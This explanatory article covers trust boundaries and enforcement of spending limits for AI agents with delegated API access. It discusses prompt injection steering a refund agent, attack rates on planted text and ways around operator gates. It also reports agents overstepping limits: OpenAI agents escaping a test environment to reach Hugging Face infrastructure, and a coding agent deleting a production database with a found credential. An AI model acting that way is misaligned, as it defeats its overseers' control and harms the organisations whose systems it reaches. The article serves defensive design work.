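# Trust boundaries between agent operators and API providers in delegated tool access

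## Who takes part in a delegated tool call, and what can each party see?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide on actions and then carries them out through other software. Most often it calls an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a company's servers accept from outside programs. In delegated tool access, the agent makes these calls with authority that someone else has given it. For example, a travel assistant books on a traveller's account, or a support agent pays out a shop's money. At least two organisations decide what the agent may do. The agent operator runs the agent, chooses its tools and usually holds its credentials. The API provider runs the service that the agent calls and decides which requests to carry out. The trust boundary between them is the line past which one party cannot see or control what the other does and must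 rely on evidence.

Operators write limits for their agents, and a limit holds only where some component checks it. A component can check a limit only if it receives the facts the limit concerns, so enforcement depends heavily on which facts each party has.

In a hypothetical example, a retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. The retailer's declared policy, its written statement of what the agent may do, allows at most $100 per refund and $2,000 per day. But the retailer's key at its payment provider can refund any of 10,000 past charges in full, the largest of which is $5,000. The key therefore permits a single refund that is 50 times the per-refund limit and 2.5 times the daily limit.

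### The parties

The user, here a customer of the retailer, makes the request that starts the work. She can ask the retailer for money but has no authority over its funds. In other deployments, the user owns the account and delegates her own authority to the agent.

The language model often belongs to a third company, and the operator reaches it through a separate API. The agent runtime is the operator's program that sends text to the model, stores the conversation and acts on the model's output. A tool server turns the model's choice of tool into a request that the outside API accepts. An authorization server issues access tokens, credentials that each permit certain requests.

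Much of this layout now follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) judged MCP to be ahead of its rivals in adoption. In MCP, the runtime is the "host". The full conversation stays with the host, and each server should receive only the context it needs. A server can be a local process or a remote service, so either the agent operator or the API provider may run it. Stripe, a payment company, offers its own MCP server.

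The Model Context Protocol specifies an optional login scheme for remote servers. It is based on OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act on an account at another service. The authorization server may run alongside the tool server or belong to a different entity. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes typical deployments as having several clients, tool servers and authorization servers, plus the databases and commercial services behind them, spread over more than one organisation.

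### One refund, from the customer's sentence to the provider's database

Suppose the customer writes in the retailer's chat window that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. She has no credentials with the payment provider, and she can stop the request only by withdrawing it. She knows whether the kettle is cracked, but nobody further along the chain can observe this.

The runtime sends the model her message, the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt, which here includes the refund policy), the order record and a list of tools. The model returns text naming a tool and its arguments, in this case a refund of 6,000 cents on this charge. The model has only the information that the runtime supplied. It can propose a refund or decline to, but it cannot issue one itself because it holds no credential.

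The runtime now either passes the proposal on or drops it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a paper on agents that share data, calls this gap between a model's decision and its effect the execution boundary and argues that enforcement is possible only there. In a test of an MCP proxy that the paper cites, the rate of unauthorised calls ranged from 48.5% to 68.5% when only the prompt restrained the agent, and from 4.0% to 37.0% when the prompt included a list of permitted tools. The rate was zero when the proxy removed the forbidden tools before the agent could discover them, but the setup nearly guaranteed this, since the agent had no forbidden tool left to call. The result also doesn't carry over to the refund agent, which needs its refund tool and can still refund the wrong amount.

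To limit the amount, the retailer can place a check, called an operator's gate, between the agent and the outside API. Here the gate would drop any call above $100. Of all the points on the operator's side, the gate has the most information available, including the conversation, the policy, the name of the model and the day's earlier calls.

The tool server then builds the request and attaches the key. In the sample code for Stripe's agent toolkit, reproduced in the tool directory Glama, the operator's program gives the key to the toolkit at start-up and gives the agent only a list of tools. The model therefore never needs to see the key. The tool server could also refuse the call, but it would have less information because it receives only the arguments and whatever else the runtime sends.

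The request now leaves the retailer with little information in it. The main fields on Stripe's *Create a refund* page are an identifier for the charge or payment, an optional amount, an optional reason (duplicate, fraudulent or requested by customer) and optional free-form metadata. The provider's verifier, the component that checks a credential and its limits before the provider acts, can confirm that the key is valid and covers refunds. Stripe also rejects any refund larger than what remains on the charge, and sends the money back to the card that paid. These limits prevent an agent from paying someone who never bought anything, but they are unrelated to the retailer's $100 limit. A call that omits the amount refunds the whole charge, so leaving it out could turn a $60 partial refund on the largest order into a $5,000 refund.

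If the request passes, the provider writes the refund to its database and returns a confirmation. The provider is the last party that can stop the refund, but it doesn't know about the kettle.

The breadth of the retailer's key is realistic. Stripe's *API permissions reference* assigns permissions by type of request, with no setting to limit the amount. The permission to write charges covers both refunds and capturing a payment. Violet connects to Stripe on its customers' behalf, and its *Stripe Scopes* asks them for this permission so that Violet can process refunds. The refund agent is realistic too. Stripe's *API keys* page explains how to tag a key as belonging to an autonomous agent, and gives refunds as an example of such an agent's work.

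### Which facts reach which party

The table lists each role as if a separate company filled it. In the retailer's case, some columns merge. The retailer runs its own tool server, and the provider issued a long-lived key directly, so individual refunds don't involve an authorization server.

| Fact | User | Operator (runtime) | Model vendor | Tool server | Authorization server | API provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
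| User's instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the text sent to the model | Only what the runtime passes on | Usually no | Only if the operator copies it into the request |
| Model used | Only if the operator discloses it | Yes | Yes | Only if the runtime passes it on | Usually no | Only if the operator states it |
| Refund amount | Yes, afterwards | Yes | Yes, as proposed | Yes | Usually no, since it acts before the call | Yes |
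| Account history | Her own purchases | Its own records, plus what it fetches | What the runtime includes | What it fetches | Usually no | Yes, all charges and refunds |
| Agent's earlier calls | No | Yes, to every provider | Those in the text it receives | Those it handled | Token requests only | Those to its own API |

No party has all the facts. The provider can compare an amount with the account's history but cannot tell whether a customer asked for the refund. The operator can tell whether the customer asked, but its information about the account may be incomplete. When checking the daily limit, for example, the runtime can count the refunds its agent sent, while the provider can count every refund on the account, including those an employee made by hand.

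### The terms of access control

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access to something. A principal is an entity that can hold permissions and serves as the unit of accountability. When an agent acts for a user, South distinguishes two authentications, one of the agent software and one of the user and her intent to delegate. For the refund, the provider performs at most one of these, because the key identifies the retailer's account and the customer does not appear as a requester.

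Authorization involves a policy decision, which determines whether the rules allow a request, and enforcement, which ensures that the decision is followed. An enforcement point is a component that can stop a request from taking effect. If the model reads "at most $100" and concludes that $5,000 is too much, it has made a policy decision. That decision is enforced only if some component would have blocked the call had the model concluded that $5,000 was allowed. Decision and enforcement can happen in different components. South recommends that tool servers leave decisions to a dedicated authorization server, which conveys the results in its tokens.

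Complete mediation means that every request passes through the enforcement point. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* give Saltzer and Schroeder's version: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The retailer's gate fails this condition if the agent can read the key from a configuration file, or if an old script still calls the provider directly. Agents do find ways around such controls. *Subjects, Not Authors* recounts a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, in a test environment without direct internet access, used a permitted software mirror to send messages to one another. They then exploited previously unknown flaws in the mirror and in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used publicly exposed credentials to reach the company's production infrastructure. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*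 (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds that complete mediation is harder to achieve for agents because one action may have effects in several tools, other agents and outside services.

A program has ambient authority when it only has to name an object and an operation, and the system allows the request based on the program's identity. The refund agent has ambient authority because it names a charge and the provider checks the permissions of the whole key, without requiring separate proof for that charge. The key is also a bearer credential, so it works for whoever holds it. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* page explains that someone who steals a full secret key can do anything in the account, while someone who steals a restricted key can do whatever that key allows.

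### The confused deputy

Ambient authority causes trouble when a program works for somebody who has less authority than it does. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the standard case, which occurred about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX, and the staff let it write to any file there so that it could record usage statistics in one of them. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

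Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and that of the user who invoked it. The compiler had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse file names in other directories, because users need those. It can't refuse names in SYSX, since some users may legitimately write there, and banning only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and prove the right to use it. The user would hand over a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

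The refund agent is in a similar position, since it has authority over 10,000 charges and reads text from people who have no such authority. Suppose a customer attaches a document to her complaint that contains an instruction to refund her $5,000 order in full. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to steer an agent by planting text in material it reads. *Agenra* (2026), a paper on a policy language for agents, assumes that such text can influence the agent's choice of operations, their arguments and their order, and notes that even a trusted retrieval tool can return attacker-written text. The difficulty is that the operator's instructions, stored memory and tool results all reach the model as one context. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found that models' internal states held traces of where each piece of text came from, yet whether the models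 made the disputed tool call still depended on the prompt. Those experiments used harmless stand-in tasks, so they do not measure how often a real attack would succeed.

Hardy's compiler carried out the operation its code specified and erred only in which file it used. With an agent, hostile text can also change which operation it chooses. Hardy's remedy still helps in part. If the agent's credential covered only this customer's charges, a call using an injected order number that belonged to someone else would fail, however the model interpreted the text. But the $5,000 order is her own, so the narrower credential would still allow that refund.

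An agent can also do something the user didn't want without an attacker being involved. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access-control framework for agents, treats even a well-intentioned agent as untrusted because models misread what users want. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) warns that a cooperative agent can go beyond its assignment simply because the credential allows it.

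Tool servers can also become confused deputies. Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* describes a proxy that connects many client programs to one outside API under a single fixed identity. When a user approves that identity, the API's authorization server records her consent in a browser cookie. An attacker then registers his own client with the proxy and sends her a crafted link. The authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. The resulting authorization code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for access. The user had approved the proxy, whose shared identity hid which client was asking. The prescribed fix is for the proxy to obtain consent for each client separately.

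### Network hops and separate control

A diagram of an agent system usually has a line wherever a request crosses a network, but not every such line is a trust boundary. Suppose the retailer moves its tool server to a machine in another data centre. Each refund now makes an extra network hop, and the connection needs encryption and authentication. But the retailer can still read that machine's logs, change its code and shut it down. It can verify for itself that the $100 check runs there, so the move doesn't affect enforcement of the policy.

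A trust boundary arises where another organisation controls what software runs, who may alter it and what is logged. If the retailer switches to a tool server that the payment provider hosts, the boundary moves to between the retailer's agent and that server, and the retailer has to take any check inside the server on trust. A toolkit that the provider wrote but the retailer runs in its own process stays on the retailer's side. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a paper on limiting the personal data in tool calls, rates the boundary between agent and tool as semi-trusted for similar reasons. The operator selects the tool, but a separate entity with its own data policies runs it, and a single user request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls.

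Control comes in degrees (a cloud host could in principle interfere with the retailer's machines), so where to draw the trust boundary is partly a judgement about whom the retailer already relies on. A third company that runs the tool server adds a second boundary. South notes that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had not fully standardised how such a server logs in to the API behind it, and that builders often wrote their own solutions. One shortcut is to forward the client's token. MCP forbids this, partly because the request may then be attributed to the wrong party in the provider's logs.

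Zhou and Zhang conclude that each trust boundary needs its own authorization decision, because a valid permission at one does not establish permission at the next. The retailer's gate may approve the $60 refund, but the provider does not see that approval. It receives a valid key and a well-formed request. If the gate fails and lets a $5,000 refund through, the provider receives the same key and the same kind of request, with a larger amount.

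## What can a policy declared by the operator actually limit?

Whether the retailer's $100 limit holds depends on which requests the provider accepts, which requests the gate lets through, and whether a request can bypass the gate.

### The sets P, G and L

Let P be the set of requests that the provider accepts with a given credential, G the set that the operator's gate lets through, and L the set that the declared policy allows. For the retailer's key, P contains refunds up to the full value of each of the 10,000 charges, while L contains only refunds of $100 or less. If the retailer has built its gate correctly, G equals L.

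A request sent through the gate succeeds only if it lies in both P and G, written P ∩ G. A request sent straight to the provider only has to lie in P. When both paths are open, the requests that can succeed by one path or the other are

(P ∩ G) ∪ P = P.

The gate no longer appears in the result. The declared limit holds on every path only if every request in P is also in L, written P ⊆ L. Under complete mediation, where the gate is the only path, the retailer can rely on a weaker condition, P ∩ G ⊆ L. A gate that matches the policy exactly meets this condition however broad the key is.

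Suppose the agent proposes a $140 refund on a $200 order. The provider would accept the request, but the gate drops it, so the refund fails. Now suppose someone copies the key to another machine and requests a full refund of the $5,000 charge. This request never reaches the gate, and the provider pays the refund. If the provider itself limited refunds on this key to $100 each, P would shrink to fit inside L, and both requests would fail whether or not they went through the gate.

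An agent can get around the gate even if no one steals a credential. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026), an article from a company that sells login and identity software, describes an incident at PocketOS in which an AI coding agent found a long-lived credential and used it to delete a production database within seconds. The credential carried far more authority than the agent's task required. P therefore has to include everything the agent can reach with any credential it can obtain. If the refund key could also create new keys or raise its own limits, its holder could do that first and then take an action the provider would otherwise have refused.

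G can also be larger than the operator thinks. If a gate compares the amount field with $100 but passes any request where that field is empty, it lets through a full refund of the $5,000 charge. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* assigns this problem to a "connector", the part of the gate that translates each call into an operation, a resource and a set of fields. If the translation leaves something out, the paper requires the operator to deny the call or govern it some other way. Hiding a tool from the agent isn't enough, because the agent may still be able to call it.

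Because of the retailer's daily limit, whether the next $60 refund belongs in L depends on how much the agent has already refunded that day, so the sets have to describe a particular moment. A provider that enforced only the $100 limit would accept fifty $100 refunds in a row against the $5,000 charge. If it also enforced the $2,000 daily limit, refunding the whole charge would take three days, which would give the retailer some chance of noticing.

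A gate can still be useful even if an agent could bypass it. An agent that misreads a customer's message will normally send its mistaken refund through the tool it has, and the gate will catch it. How often gates catch such mistakes has to be measured. The derivation covers the worst case, in which only the provider's rules limit what the agent can do.

### Narrowing authority, and trying to widen it

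Because P ∩ G is never larger than P, an operator can use a gate to give up authority but not to gain any. If the retailer rewrote its gate to allow refunds of $6,000, the provider would still refuse to return more than the customer had paid.

*If Agents Were Angels* builds the same rule into the operator's own side. In its design, a data policy owner (whoever is responsible for the data source) writes a policy that sets the maximum an agent may do, and whoever builds a particular agent writes a second policy for it. Every call starts out denied. Only the owner's policy can make it eligible to proceed, and the agent's policy can then deny it or hold it for approval. The backend credential stays outside this calculation and caps whatever comes out. Suppose the retailer's finance department allows its agents refunds of up to $500 and the support team sets $100 for this one. On the largest charge,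 the highest refund that can get through is

min($5,000, $500, $100) = $100.

If the support team wrote $1,000 instead, the result would be $500. If finance also raised its figure to $10,000, the result would be $1,000. No pair of figures could bring it above $5,000. The paper proves that the agent's policy cannot widen the owner's ceiling, but the proof assumes that the platform attaches the agent's identity to each call by a route the agent can't influence. Otherwise, an agent could bypass its own policy and be limited only by the owner's ceiling.

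The operator can gain authority only from someone who has it, so declaring a policy neither gives the operator authority nor imposes a duty on the provider. The retailer might write in its policy file that the payment provider must reject refunds above $100, but the provider's servers never read that file. The retailer could also put "maximum $100" in the free-form metadata of every request, but a provider with no rule that acts on the field would store the words and pay the $5,000. A thief using the key would also leave the words out. A contract can oblige the provider to build such a rule and give the retailer a claim if it fails to, but P is unchanged until the rule is running.

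To find out which situation it is in, the retailer can use a key with the same permissions, skip the gate and request a $101 refund in the provider's test environment, if there is one. If the refund goes through, the $100 limit exists only on the retailer's side.

### Three ways to make the limit hold

The retailer can put the key behind a gate that no request can bypass, which makes P ∩ G fit inside L. It can also shrink P, either by having someone issue a credential that permits less or by asking the provider to store the limit and apply it to every request.

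These differ most clearly when the operator is dishonest. The original example doesn't show this because the retailer runs the agent with its own money. If the retailer instead hires an outside support firm to run the refund agent, the firm becomes the operator, and the retailer is the account owner whose money is at stake.

| Way to make the limit hold | A thief copies the credential and asks for $5,000 | The support firm itself asks for $5,000 | Whom the retailer still has to trust |
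|---|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps the full key behind its own gate | The provider pays | The provider pays | The firm, its gate and everyone who can reach the key |
| The firm receives only a narrower credential | The provider refuses | The provider refuses, unless the firm can obtain a broader credential | The issuer, the provider's verifier and whoever holds the broader credential |
| The provider stores the limit and applies it | The provider refuses | The provider refuses, unless the firm can change the setting | The provider and whoever can change the setting |

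Making a gate the only path to the API needs no cooperation from the provider, so it is often the only choice, as it is for amount limits on Stripe's keys. But *If Agents Were Angels* lists many things that must be trusted: the platform, the proxy that does the checking, the connector, the policy owner and the backend that carries out the request. Its guarantees exclude a compromised proxy, malicious policy authors, supply-chain attacks and any path that avoids the proxy. A dishonest support firm would fall under several of these exclusions, because it runs the gate and can change G whenever it likes, and it can also use the key directly without going through the gate. The retailer could avoid this by running the gate itself, keeping the key and letting the firm's agent reach only the gate. The retailer's gate would then constrain the firm as a provider's verifier would.

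**A narrower credential.** The limit is built into the credential, so it also applies to anyone who steals it. The retailer has to put the old, broad key out of the firm's reach, since issuing a narrower one doesn't restrict it. It also relies on the issuer to base the limit on the right facts. Okta tested this on a payroll tool with separate permissions for reading one's own salary, reading everyone's and changing anyone's. An engineer entitled only to the first asked for more through an agent. The authorization server issued a token that could read and change every salary in the company when Okta had registered the agent as an ordinary service application, but refused the same request when Okta had registered it as an agent tied to the user it served. Okta sells the second arrangement and ran the test itself, so the result doesn't show how common the fault is, but it does show that an authorization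 server can issue a valid token that exceeds the user's own authority if nothing in the exchange requires it to check that authority.

The provider can store the limit itself, for example as a record that this key may refund at most $100 at a time, and check it before paying. This limit binds the support firm only if the firm lacks the authority to change it. If the firm manages the key through the retailer's administrator login, it can raise the limit to $5,000, make the refund and lower the limit again. The retailer also has to trust the provider to apply the limit on every route into its system, including older versions of the API and bulk operations.

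Some dishonest actions would stay within L, and none of the three arrangements would stop them. For example, the firm could refund $100 at a time to accomplices who had bought something from the shop and had no complaint. Each refund would look to the provider like the one for the cracked kettle.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025 an intruder used credentials stolen from one agent operator against hundreds of its customers, in effect bypassing any policy the operator enforced on its agent. The operator was Salesloft, a sales-software company whose product Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own customers. Each connection gave Drift OAuth tokens that Salesforce would accept for that customer's account. Salesforce was therefore the API provider, and the customers were the account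 owners who had delegated access.

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of Mandiant, the security firm Salesloft hired to investigate. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded material from several repositories. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the self-regulatory body of US brokerage firms, instead attributes the token theft to earlier phishing or social engineering. Mandiant examined the systems the tokens came from, so its account deserves more weight.

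*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used these tokens to export records in bulk from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. Much of the traffic came from anonymising Tor nodes and rented cloud servers, and some of it carried the label of a common Python library. Salesforce accepted the requests because the tokens were valid, and the investigators found no flaw in the core Salesforce platform. The language model played no part in the theft, and any limits Drift's software placed on the chat agent had no effect because the requests never passed through that software.

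Cloudflare (2025), a network-services company that used Drift on its website, reported that the intruder first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August from an Amazon cloud address. Two days later the intruder looked up the account's API limits, which Cloudflare believes was a way to stay under them and avoid detection. On 17 August, from a different hosting company, the intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had sometimes pasted credentials into those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Larsen and colleagues judged that collecting such credentials was the main purpose of the campaign, so one token with broad access could lead to the theft of others.

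The damage was more limited where a provider's rules were narrower. The intruder also held tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail from what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for accounts that someone had connected to Drift, not for others at the same company.

The usual figure for the number of affected organisations is 700, but "hundreds" is a safer claim. Google's threat analysts told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. FINRA's alert drops the qualifier and says the breach affected more than 700. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that lost business contacts and basic case data, refers to hundreds in *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025), as does Cloudflare.

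The intruder also tried a stolen token on the Salesforce account of Okta, another Drift customer. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attempts failed because the company had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from a list of permitted network addresses, and the intruder's were not on it. In the notation above, Okta had shrunk P for its own account. It had done so at the provider, so the check applied even to requests made with a stolen token.

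The case is a clean test because every customer had access to the same declared limit. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that Salesloft had declared Drift's address ranges before the attack. After the thefts, Clari/Salesloft told partners that all Drift traffic should come from those addresses, and that they should treat any other successful connection with a Drift token as suspect. Salesforce accepted the token at Cloudflare from rented servers with no connection to Drift, but did not accept it at Okta, which had turned the declaration into a rule at Salesforce.

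There is less evidence that restrictions of this kind helped in general. Okta's is the only first-hand account here that credits them, the company has products to sell, and nobody has published a comparison of customers with and without the setting. Customers could also escape the Salesforce theft for other reasons. Elastic, a search-software company that used Drift, found its Salesforce environment unaffected but one email account exposed through the email integration. Still, Okta's logs recorded actual attempts with a stolen token and why they failed, which is good evidence of how the restriction worked in that case. Okta reported the same outcome when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another software supplier, beginning in late October 2025. Cloudflare recommended address restrictions after the Drift thefts, as did the FBI in *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising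 Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025).

A network restriction limits where a request comes from but not its content. The intruder had been inside Drift's own cloud systems, and requests sent from there might well have come from a permitted address, in which case the token would still have worked. Customers can use the control only if the provider offers it, and Okta complains that many providers don't. Even when it is offered, it covers only the requests that the provider checks. In a support article about its own login service, Okta explains that it checks the network address when a user first signs in but not on later requests to refresh the token. Refresh requests from outside the company network would therefore succeed even if an administrator had declared "company network only".

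The thefts from Salesforce ended when the provider's side stopped accepting the tokens. On 20 August, twelve days after the campaign began, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token, and the FBI considers that this ended the intruder's access through the app. Some customers had instead connected Drift to other services with API keys they managed themselves. Clari/Salesloft could only advise these customers to revoke the keys, because each customer had to do so directly with the provider that accepted them.

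## How well do checks on the operator's side work?

Even when every request passes through the operator's gate, the retailer's $100 limit holds only if the gate checks the amount. Common agent software checks which tool the model chose, but not the amount.

### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

An operator exposes a tool by putting it on the list that the runtime gives the model. Authorising a call is a separate decision about one use of that tool, with particular values. The list doesn't distinguish a $60 refund from a $5,000 one. Runtimes often also check a call against a schema, which describes the tool's fields and their types, but both refunds pass because 6,000 cents and 500,000 cents are both whole numbers. *ToolFence* (2026), a paper on authorising agents' tool calls, gives the example of a money-transfer tool where the model can fill in any recipient once the operator allows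 the tool.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) audited the public source code of three common packages. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general frameworks for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to Stripe. None of the three had a default check that compares a call's actual values with a policy before the tool acts and refuses the call if the comparison fails.

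LangChain's runtime finds the tool named in the model's output and runs it with the model's arguments, usually after checking their types. Developers can attach callbacks, functions that the framework runs at set moments, but the value a callback returns doesn't reliably stop the call. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, then passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit has two coarse limits, a list of permitted actions and the API key's permissions. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplied.

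Operators can add the missing check themselves. LangChain supplies a component that pauses a tool call until a person approves it, and LangChain's *human in the loop* explains that developers configure it by tool name. If the retailer switched on the default setting for its refund tool, someone there would have to approve every refund, including the one for the kettle.

The audit covered default behaviour in specific versions of the code, so it doesn't show how many deployed agents lack the check. It also left out the internals of the tool server that Stripe hosts. To show the effect of the default, Mellafe Zuvic sent an unauthorised change of payout account through real LangChain tools connected to a mock merchant, and the change went through. A companion test suggests that models often propose such calls when they read text planted by an attacker. The average attempt rate was 60.3% across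 12 low-cost models and 18.9% across 15 flagship models. The models made these attempts in a sandbox, on test material that the same researcher wrote.

### ScopeGate's five checks

Mellafe Zuvic built a gate called ScopeGate to fill this gap. Its policy must come from the operator's own data, never from a model's output, because text that misled the agent could otherwise loosen the rule too. The checks on the $60 kettle refund would run as follows.

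1. **Scope.** The policy must list the refund tool, and it does. ScopeGate refuses any tool that the policy leaves out.
2. **Authorization.** Where the policy restricts an argument, the value must be on an approved list. At the start of the chat, the retailer could load the customer's own charges from its order database. The kettle's charge is among them.
3. **Money ceiling.** The amount must be a finite number from zero up to the ceiling, here $100. A $60 refund passes and a $5,000 refund fails. A call with no amount also fails, so leaving the field empty can't trigger a full refund.
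4. **Idempotency.** The runtime must supply an idempotency key, an identifier that marks repeats of the same request, so that a retry after a lost connection doesn't pay the customer twice. ScopeGate only confirms that the key is present. The tool or the provider has to recognise the repeat.
5. **Default deny.** The call proceeds only if it has passed every check, and an error along the way counts as a refusal.

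None of these checks adds up earlier refunds. Twenty-one refunds of $100 on different charges would all pass, even though they total more than the $2,000 daily limit. To enforce that limit, the gate needs a running total, and if the retailer runs several copies of the gate, they need to share it. Two copies with separate counters could let through $4,000. *ZeroGate* (2026), a paper on faster gates for agents, notes that copying a gate's database cannot enforce a shared quota.

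ScopeGate allowed none of the 48 unauthorised calls in a fixed test set. In a second test, another model had 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal before trying again. It attempted 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. Nine other rounds produced malformed requests, and two produced legitimate calls that went through.

ScopeGate's designer also wrote the fixed tests, and used them to find and repair a fault in an earlier prototype, whose amount check accepted a value that wasn't a number. This is a good use of tests, but a gate repaired until it passes a set of tests will score zero failures on that set. The 29 adaptive attempts are somewhat better evidence, though they come from one attacking model with a small budget.

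ScopeGate also refused none of 10 legitimate calls. Ten calls are too few to show that false refusals are rare. If the calls were independent, a gate that wrongly refused 26% of legitimate calls would still allow ten in a row about 5% of the time.

### Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement

ScopeGate can only allow or refuse a call. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* describes a design called Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), which can also change the request on its way out and the response on its way back. The paper's four authors work at Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the system. They tested a simplified version and published its code.

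Suppose the refund agent looks up the customer's orders before proposing a refund. The proxy selects the policy for this agent, and the connector translates the call. The gate then applies that policy under the data owner's ceiling and permits the call, denies it or holds it until someone decides.

If the gate permits the call, the proxy narrows the request to meet the conditions in both policies. For example, it might change a search for all orders into a search for this customer's orders, with at most 100 results. If the policies set different caps, the lowest one applies. The proxy then sends the request with a credential that the agent never holds.

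When the response comes back, the proxy first drops any records that either policy excludes. It then removes fields the agent doesn't need, such as a home address, and masks sensitive text in what remains before passing the response to the model. This protects the customer's data because a model cannot repeat a card number it never received. Filtering can also remove a field that contains planted instructions.

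The evaluation used 71 tasks on mock versions of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which handles requests to IT departments. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Each of the 17 combinations of model and setup attempted every task three times, for a total of 3,621 trials. The primary comparison was between agents given six written rules for handling data and agents given the same rules plus OBPE.

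A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change reached the backend. The table gives unweighted rates across the four models. The last two rows use the primary judge's scores.

| Outcome | No written rules | Written rules | Written rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
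| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change reached the backend | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful completion | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The written rules reduced what the answers revealed but barely changed what reached the model or the backend. In a separate test on Sonnet, a second model reviewed the agent's messages, but 58.6% of trials still failed because the review came after the tools had acted.

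Some groups of related tasks were much larger than others, so the main analysis gave each group equal weight. OBPE reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points in this analysis (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). OBPE also reduced failures when an attacking model adapted its requests over several turns, from 173 of 231 completed trials with written rules alone to 2 of 227 with OBPE added. A fault in the mock systems affected 116 trials in the primary contrast, but excluding these trials changed the estimate only slightly, to 40.5 points.

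Most of the headline improvement comes from keeping data away from the model. For the refund agent, the closest measure is forbidden changes, which fell from 5.5% to zero, but none of those changes involved a spending limit. The released code can lower an argument to a cap, but the trials never used this feature, and the rule for totals over time has been designed but not implemented. If the agent asked for $140 and the proxy lowered it to $100, the customer would receive less than she expected unless the retailer made the change visible.

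Fulfilment fell from 79.1% to 60.9% under OBPE, but much of this drop may be intended. For 12 of the 71 tasks, the policy required the proxy to refuse or hold the request, and agents fulfilled none of these tasks under OBPE. They make up 17% of the set, so they could account for up to 17 of the 18 percentage points lost. Among the permitted tasks, agents fulfilled 90.0% of trials on the five that OBPE left unchanged and 71.7% on the 54 where it altered the request or response.

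Safe and useful completion means that the agent did the permitted work with no failure and no disclosure of protected facts. OBPE raised this measure by 21.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 35.2) when one language model judged the results and by 19.1 points when another did, with each group of tasks weighted equally. No person checked the models' scores. The measure also favours controls like OBPE, because a completed task doesn't count if a failure occurred along the way. Still, preventing failures would not have raised the score if the agents had stopped doing permitted work.

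In 1,065 trials with full OBPE, four final answers still contained a protected email address that had never reached the model. The agents had worked it out from a visible name and the organisation's usual address format. In another trial, an agent learned about a hidden field from the number of records that matched its searches. Removing a value from a response therefore doesn't stop an agent from inferring it. Rounding the counts or limiting related searches might help, but the trials tested neither.

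### The Open Agent Passport and APort Vault

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, proposes a standard form of gate, the Open Agent Passport, for use with several agent frameworks. The passport is a signed record of an agent's identity, the kinds of action it may take and its limits. The core of the design is an authorization function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

The function takes the proposed tool call T, the passport P and the set of policy rules Π. It returns a signed log entry L and a decision D to allow the call, deny it or escalate it to a person. The same inputs must always give the same decision, so no language model is involved. If the passport is invalid or the rules are unavailable, the function denies the call.

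For the kettle refund, the function first confirms that the passport is active and covers refunds. It then finds the refund rules and checks that the agent's identity has the level of verification they require. Under the specification's example rules, the function denies a refund if the amount exceeds the passport's limit per transaction, the currency is unsupported or the reason code isn't on the approved list. With a limit of $100, it allows a refund of $60 and denies one of $5,000. If the passport requires human approval, the function should escalate a call that passes these rules, but the reference implementation did not yet include this step.

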